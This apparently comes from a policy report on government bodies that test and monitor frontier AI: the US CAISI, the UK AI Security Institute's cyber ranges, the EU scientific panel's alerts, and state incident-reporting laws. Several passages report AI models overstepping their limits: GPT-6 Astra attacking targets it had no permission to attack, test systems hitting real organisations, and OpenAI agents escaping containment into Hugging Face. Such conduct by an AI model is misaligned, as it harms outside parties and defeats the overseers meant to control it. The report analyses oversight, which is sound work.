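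According to a timeline on the EA Crux Project wiki, the institute signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and in November it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 but kept the institute. That May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that, according to a draft press release, the institute's responsibilities would stay largely the same.

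On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name for the institute, without the word "safety". The center would now be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. MacKenzie's employer, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

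The mission of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as reproduced by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, included looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and tracking international competition. It also included protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is a trade office's job. The center kept its duty to evaluate models for security risks, but it now had to promote the interests of some of the companies it tested.

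In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave the center many more tasks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger center, notes that the plan's recommendations do not bind agencies.

CAISI has a small staff, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider the agency's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what their developers intend.

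The center's leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House forced him out four days after he started. The Hill attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Chris Fall replaced him and resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though The Hill reported that the job had always been temporary. Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to head NIST.

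### From agreement to result

Pre-release testing begins with a voluntary agreement. On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they build on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

The company then gives the center access to a model that the public cannot yet use. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers may not otherwise see what the model could do for someone who got around its refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where staff can use questions that would be dangerous to publish.

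Next, the evaluators measure abilities that bear on national security, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. The Institute for Progress explains that a model's score depends heavily on the software and tools around it, so evaluators have to try many arrangements to find the most it can do. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it failed because a question was flawed or succeeded by trying every possible answer.

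The company can use the findings to improve its product, but the public learns of them only if someone publishes them. Officials from other agencies may take part in the evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

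DualChem, a test published in October 2026, gives an idea of what such measurements look like. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it in partnership with the center, which chose chemistry as the subject. Its 600 questions cover topics such as designing molecules and carrying out syntheses. Experts wrote questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

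Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best models reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's risks were. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

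The finding about refusals is more useful as a warning than the accuracy scores. A score of 67% shows what a model knows, but not how much the model would help a novice. Measuring that requires comparing novices with and without the model. The center is still working out how to do this well, and NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide until 22 February 2027. The pace is also a concern, because the first test came 20 months after Scale and the center announced their partnership in February 2025, and companies released several generations of models in that time.

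### The order of 2 June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a large jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. The Institute for Progress says the government had more than a year's warning and was still largely unprepared. The White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks after Mythos came out, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still had no access to it.

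Trump responded with an executive order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention the center and gives the main testing jobs to the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

| Task | Who leads | Role for the center |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tests of models' cyberattack skills | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Commerce advises through NIST |
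| Deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | None specified |
| Voluntary early access to those models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Commerce advises through NIST |
| Clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | None specified |

The agencies had 60 days to design the tests and the access scheme. Companies may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under the order, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

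There is a good argument for giving this work to the NSA. Its staff know how foreign governments break into networks, much of that knowledge is secret, and they can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target. The order covers only cyber skills, so it left the center's voluntary evaluations of chemical and biological risks in place.

But the order also gave companies a second place to take their models, less than a month after NIST described the center as the industry's primary contact. When the White House later announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, it did not name the center among the agencies involved.

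The center had little influence over the most important decisions about individual models that year, according to Transformer. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The center seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. But the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The center had apparently tested the model and officials could have heard the results, so the warning chain probably failed at the step of persuading them. It is also possible that the center's findings supported several different decisions.

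### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center because of national-security concerns. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in a critical tracker of government actions, describes this as politically motivated suppression of research. Transformer also reports that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments that month. Neither quotes a written instruction, so it is unclear whether the ban was meant to cover every report or only some.

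A government can have sound reasons to keep the details of such reports private. An account of a model's hacking skills shows criminals which model to use, and a description of the tests can help a developer train a model to pass them. Neither reason requires the center to withhold a summary that would let a hospital or bank know which models are unsafe.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a more commercial argument in a 26 June letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help American researchers and that the center had publicly exposed security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. He supported the administration's work on cybersecurity and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted the NSA and the center to work together. He asked the officials to let the center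 publish its research "to the extent possible".

Budd's request was mild, and he belongs to the president's party, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as partisan. His letter cited two of the center's evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, both covering DeepSeek. His office's announcement had a blunter title, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

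If either official replied, the answer did not settle the matter. At a House hearing in July, Kratsios said the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The remark supported the center's work but did not explain the instruction. Members of Congress were asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That autumn, the White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the center.

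The same story, dated 8 November, goes too far in saying that the center "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of publications includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the instruction became public. It also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, as well as joint work with the UK AI Security Institute and guidance on preparing for incidents.

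The center therefore resumed some publishing, or never stopped completely. The newer items are mostly about Chinese models and general methods, while the complaint in Congress was about missing reports on how safely certain systems performed. Officials may have let the center publish its findings on Chinese models but kept those on unreleased American ones within the government, which would explain both. This is an inference from the titles, and no official has described such a rule.

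It would also be a smaller change than the June headlines suggested, because the center had seldom published its findings about American models. But it would leave outsiders better informed about Chinese models than American ones. A company choosing between the two could read about the Chinese model's security flaws but would have to take the developer's word on the American model's security.

### The Super Intelligence Force

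At the end of September the White House announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", asked the companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will check whether they keep their promises.

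On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Neither article lists a member from the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles.

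The announcement made the Force responsible for coordinating federal AI policy and for consulting companies, consumers, religious groups and others, but gave it no testing duties. The center lost a coordinating role to the Force that it had mostly held on paper. It was supposed to coordinate evaluations with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, but unlike Clayton and Bessent, it never had the rank to settle disputes among them.

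By late October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its formal duties had changed little. NIST's page of the same name still describes it as industry's main contact, responsible for signing voluntary agreements and leading unclassified evaluations.

A less visible change, in whom the center reports to, may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not confirm their account. Some people think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry.

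The arrangement could give the center the direct route to the White House that it lacked during the dispute over Mythos. But because the arrangement is informal, there may be no record of what the staff reported or what anyone asked them to change. The center also has no permanent director who could object to such requests.

### Ten, fifteen and a hundred million dollars

People who describe the center's budget use very different figures, mainly because they are counting different things.

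| Amount per year | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of a $10 million government loan |
| $20 million | Limit in the House bill for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress estimate for a limited center |
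| $84 million | Its estimate for a center able to do everything in the AI Action Plan |
| $100 million | Proposal by Representative Jay Obernolte |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology, and covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. It raised the center's 2026 budget from $10 million to about $15 million. If Congress keeps appropriating $10 million and nobody replaces the loan, the budget will fall by a third.

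The Institute for Progress based its estimates on conversations with testing organisations and on staffing at similar bodies. It puts the full cost of a technical expert at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 experts and leave nothing for computing. Its $84 million estimate includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. The institute wants the center to grow, but its estimate for a limited center is close to the $27 million that the administration requested before Mythos appeared.

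Obernolte, a California Republican, has not published a comparable calculation for his $100 million. He told the House science committee that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed. His figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, since Britain gives its equivalent body six to ten times as much as the American center receives, depending on the estimate and whether it includes the loan.

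More money would not have prevented the events of 2026. Nobody cut the center's appropriation that year, and the administration was asking Congress to raise it.

### What the bills would protect

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte sponsors, has moved further than any other proposal. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft text of 16 June, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and establish it in law within NIST.

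The bill would entitle the director to join any interagency White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would have helped in one of the disputes of 2026 by giving the center the right to take part when officials argued about Mythos. Officials could still have ignored its findings, because nobody would have to respond to an assessment.

The law would give the director very little protection. The commerce secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term and would not need Senate approval, unlike the head of the Office of Financial Research. The White House could have removed Burns just as easily under it.

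Publication would be optional, but the director could release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so the decision would at least be the director's. That wording would make a White House order to publish nothing harder to defend, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss has little reason to resist one. The center would also need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had provided, so a company could block the most useful parts of an unfavourable report.

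The bill would require the commerce secretary to report to Congress each year on the center's budget, staff shortages and new AI capabilities that could affect national security, including those the director expects in the coming years. The requirement to report on capabilities is the closest the bill comes to a duty to warn. But the report would come from the secretary, who could edit it first.

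The law would expire after five years. It would authorise $20 million a year, less than the administration asked for in fiscal 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Transformer reports that House rules stopped lawmakers from going above $20 million. At the committee's meeting, Obernolte withdrew an amendment for $100 million and another that would have removed a 15-person limit on experts the center could hire on special terms.

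Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted the broader Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million and move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would license private auditors, and frontier companies would have to hire one but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats objected to that provision, and their opposition left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

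Another proposal would require companies to submit models to the center before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The plan would therefore depend on the center's staffing, and an administration that disliked the requirement could defeat it by leaving posts empty.

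The EPIC Act would create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships that a $10 million budget cannot, but it would also let AI companies fund the body that tests their models. The bill would need strict rules on donors to keep them from influencing the center.

A permanent center has broad support. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* notes that members of both parties have introduced bills for one in both chambers. The stronger objections are about details, such as where to put it. Congress could permanently place the center in the wrong department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome a finding that would delay a profitable product. The bill allows but does not require the secretary to study a move within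 the department. Some lawmakers have privately discussed the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets.

The bill would also bar every level of government from using the information that companies give the center to regulate those companies' related activities. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but a regulator could learn of a serious danger and be unable to use the evidence. A supporter of regulation might reasonably prefer no law to one with that clause. On balance the bill would help, because a president can now close the center with a signature. But few of its provisions would stop an administration from keeping the center open and ignoring it.

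### Political direction or lost capacity?

Much of what has happened to the center is ordinary political direction. An elected government may decide that Chinese models deserve more attention or that the NSA is better at judging hacking skills, and the administration announced both decisions openly. It could legally make them because Congress had never set the center's duties.

The evidence of drift is mixed. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. Its recent publications have leaned towards guidance and Chinese models, but publications are a small part of its output. The question can't be settled without knowing how many of the center's evaluations since June 2025 covered unreleased American models, and the center has not released that number.

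Capture by AI companies is a real risk for the center because they decide whether it can see their unreleased models, they employ many of the people it would like to hire, and its mission includes serving them. But there is little sign that capture has happened, and no company is known to have persuaded the center to change a finding. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money, though it may have done so because it prefers a voluntary tester to a regulator. The known pressure came from the White House, which removed one director over his links to an AI company.

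Loss of capacity best fits the events since April 2026. The center kept its appropriation but lost a director it had just recruited, then his replacement, and at least some of its freedom to publish. The Associated Press reports other departures. The center could still warn officials privately, which matters more for a warning office than warning the public, but the disputes over Mythos and GPT-5.6 suggest that those warnings had little influence.

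There are also signs that the center finds less than it could. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This is not proof of weaker testing, because companies choose what to include and some of the center's findings may be secret, but the British institute has more than three times the staff.

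The loss is partial, and some of it would be easy to reverse. The administration could appoint a permanent director and allow the center to publish. Neither step needs a new law, and both could happen within weeks. Replacing the experts who have left would take much longer, because such experts can earn far more at the companies whose models they would test.

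## The UK AI Security Institute, the EU's scientific panel and the US state reporting offices

While the American center was losing some of its freedom to publish in the summer of 2026, its British counterpart kept naming the models it tested and publishing their results. The European Union instead has a panel of outside experts who can send its regulator a formal alert. California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on requiring AI companies to report on themselves.

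### A testing institute with no legal powers

In spring 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up a task force, with £100 million, to study the most capable AI models. That November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute stopped covering bias and freedom of speech. It continued to cover the dangers of weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and gained a team that works on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

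The change was smaller than the one in Washington four months later, because Kyle did not also make the institute the industry's point of contact with government. A narrower remit makes it clearer which dangers the institute must not miss. But discrimination by AI systems can build up slowly without any single alarming event, and after the change the institute was no longer responsible for noticing it.

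In 2025 the institute said it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, far more than the American center, but it has no more legal authority. On its page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot require companies to provide a model or delay a release. Kyle said in November 2024 that the government would make companies' testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Two years later it was still part of the department, so a minister could change its remit again as easily as Kyle did.

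Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. At the 2023 summit the leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not done so. Access has improved since. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and in November 2026 it had four days to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

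The institute depends on OpenAI for access but has still published findings that embarrass the company. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which it published on 28 September 2026, reports that the model attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other organisations install. The testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and they turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity. They used other language models to simulate everything it encountered, so nothing it did could affect a real system.

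The institute had good reason to simulate the targets, because a body that tests dangerous abilities can cause the harm it is looking for. In several incidents that year, AI systems taking part in security tests had attacked real organisations outside the test. The institute's post cites reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, a news story about Meta, and an incident report on its own blog.

### The warning of 1 December 2026

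The institute runs its hardest hacking tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an OpenAI model soon became the second to complete one of these simulations.

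The institute then built harder ranges, including one called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted by its designers, so a model had to find a way in that its builders did not know about.

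The spring results in the table come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the Zero Energy results come from Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
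| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

In under eight months, the best result went from three successes in ten on a weak network to twelve in twelve on a hardened one. Twelve out of twelve implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on that network. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

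Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of the test. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing defenders probably matter most, because a competent team might notice an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run, though the fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes. The safeguards matter less to a warning office, since another developer may release an equally capable model with weaker ones. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge, because a head start can save a little time or spare the attacker the hardest step.

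The result also made the range less useful for testing later models. When every run succeeds, the range can still show that the next model is faster or cheaper, but not that it can break into something better defended. The spring analysis summarised in techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* found that these capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. At that pace they would more than double during the five months needed to build another Zero Energy. By December the institute had also tested only OpenAI's models on the range, although it expected to test other developers' later.

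The warning named no official who had to decide anything. On the day the institute reported, the cyber-defence agency, the NCSC, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. A company could act on that advice the same afternoon, but it could not have done so with the Bank of England's description of subprime lending in April 2007.

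But companies had heard much of it before. After the findings on Mythos in the spring, the UK government had written an open letter urging business leaders to follow the agency's advice and sign up for its free alerts about possible attacks. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that officials have recommended basic measures such as patching for years, that companies have adopted them unevenly, and that governments have failed to change this quickly enough. A sharper warning to the same companies may do little more than the last one, because they don't have to reply.

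The report also came about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and the launch came within about a week of the end of testing. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating that the institute's results support, so the public already knew that the developer considered it dangerous. The report added independent evidence, but it came too late to give defenders time to prepare before the model became available. No law required OpenAI to wait for the results.

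### How the EU's qualified alert works

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they work, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2026. Other parts of the Act will apply later than planned. For example, some organisations using high-risk systems need not assess the effects on people's fundamental rights until 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

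The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) gives two grounds for an alert. The panel may suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or think that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert must identify a contact at the company, set out the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons.

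The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the EU's scientific panel issues alerts. Any members may start drafting an alert on their own initiative, but more than half of the whole panel must vote to send it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do, counted from when it has all the information it asks for.

If the office acts, it can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model itself, or ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

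If the office decides not to act, it must close the alert, but the regulation does not require it to explain why. It does have to give the panel its reasons when it refuses the panel's request that the Commission demand information from a company. It must also report regularly on such requests to the AI Board, where the member states sit. The office has to inform the Board before it acts on an alert, but not when it closes one. The panel's warnings therefore get a faster decision than the European Systemic Risk Board can require, but less explanation if the office decides to do nothing.

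Outsiders might never learn that an alert existed. The regulation lists what the panel's secretariat must publish, including members' declarations of interest and most formal opinions, but does not mention alerts by name. Secrecy can be sensible while a company is still fixing a dangerous flaw, but the argument for it is much weaker once the AI Office has closed the case. Publishing the alert then, with the office's reasons, would let others judge the decision.

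### Who sits on the panel, and who pays them

The European Commission announced the scientific panel's members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the maximum the regulation allows, and each serves a renewable two-year term. Most are academics. Ten come from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. These include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, and Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

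Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. These rules guard reasonably well against capture by developers, though somebody still has to judge which contracts could affect independence.

The panel is less independent of the AI Office, which receives its warnings. The office provides the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only if that secretariat proposes and agrees to them. Members who want information from a company need the support of a third of the panel, currently 20 people, and the office can still refuse the request.

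The pay rules also favour the AI Office's priorities. Experts earn fees for leading or contributing to tasks the office requests. The regulation does not provide a fee for alerts that members draft on their own initiative, so they must write them in their spare time and then persuade at least 31 of the 60 members to vote for them. Most experts who join such a panel probably care about more than the fee, but the arrangement still makes it easier to answer the office's questions than to raise a danger it has not asked about. The panel could drift into general consulting as a result.

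The majority rule has a similar effect. It protects companies from one expert's mistaken alarm and gives an alert more weight. But 30 members could be convinced that a model is dangerous and still be unable to send an alert. The panel may make a majority easier to reach through its rules of procedure, which can include a "silence procedure" that counts members as agreeing if they do not object by a deadline.

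### Why there may have been no alert yet

There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions none, and neither does the Commission's page about the panel. A confidential alert is possible but unlikely, because the AI Office was already acting on the most obvious subject for one.

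That subject was a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped from tests. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. It discussed the incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of AI improving itself. The AI Office then sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, including some from panel members. It asked for every instance in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response.

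The experts' first contribution was therefore to improve questions that the regulator already wanted to ask. This work was useful and reached the companies within weeks. The alert will matter more when the panel sees a danger that the AI Office would rather not pursue, and the events of that autumn don't show how either side would behave in that case.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that a model that escaped before its release was not yet covered, and that the panel had no grounds for an alert about it. Yet the escape of an unreleased model is the sort of early sign that a warning body should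 report. The AI Office's questions went beyond this narrow reading and covered all breaches of containment.

Others doubt that the office can verify the information it receives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of the Commission's enforcement. In November, three advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

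### What California requires

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, reports about AI go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), a company has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. Members of the public can also report incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

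The report can be short. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. The office would have to ask follow-up questions to learn much about the cause.

The definition of an incident is much narrower than the name suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds:

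- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

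If nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted the deception clause or counted as harm from a catastrophic risk. An engineer would regard it as a serious near miss. Mine inspectors record dangerous conditions before anyone is injured, but most of California's definition applies only after someone has been. The legislature may have wanted to avoid too many trivial reports, but its threshold could leave the office with very few reports of any kind.

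A separate duty gives better early warning. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover unreleased models, over which the EU's powers are least certain. However, the company writes the assessment and decides how to summarise it, and the summaries are confidential.

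### New York, Illinois and the question of who reads the reports

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025 that reports under the law would go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The Paypers, a payments industry news outlet, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

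| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Publication | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office |

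New York's deadline is much shorter, though a company can delay the start of the 72 hours by taking longer to decide that an incident has occurred. The penalties are modest in both states. For a company at New York's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least fifteen times as large. A lawsuit over a concealed incident might hurt the company's reputation more than its finances.

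Illinois's law, SB 315, is broadly similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it adds a check that the other two lack. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028. An auditor can examine records that a company would leave out of a short incident report. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a reason to keep their clients happy, as rating agencies did before 2008, when banks paid for the credit ratings that investors relied on too heavily.

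SB 53 requires California's office to review every incident report from a developer, but it sets no minimum number of staff and does not require any of them to understand AI. Officials who organise evacuations may be very good at acting on a clear emergency, but judging whether a four-line account of a model's odd behaviour matters is a different skill, and California would have to hire or borrow people who have it. New York put its new office in an established financial regulator, which gives it experienced investigators and lawyers, but it will also need to recruit technical experts.

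The public will see little of the incident reports California receives. The state exempts them from its public-records law, and its first yearly summary, due in 2027, will combine incidents and remove the companies' names. Because there are only a handful of large developers, even an anonymous account may reveal which company was involved, so officials could feel obliged to keep the summary vague. The state can pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but none of them has to respond.

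## What the cases have in common and what they imply for watching AI

Officials in California can send an AI company's incident report to the governor, who does not have to reply. Half of the eight offices compared below have had the same problem. The comparison includes the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to represent mining monitors and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to represent the bodies that governments set up after 2008 to watch the financial system. It leaves out the American state offices that collect AI incident reports because they are too new.

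| Office | Legal basis | Who pays | Right to information | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
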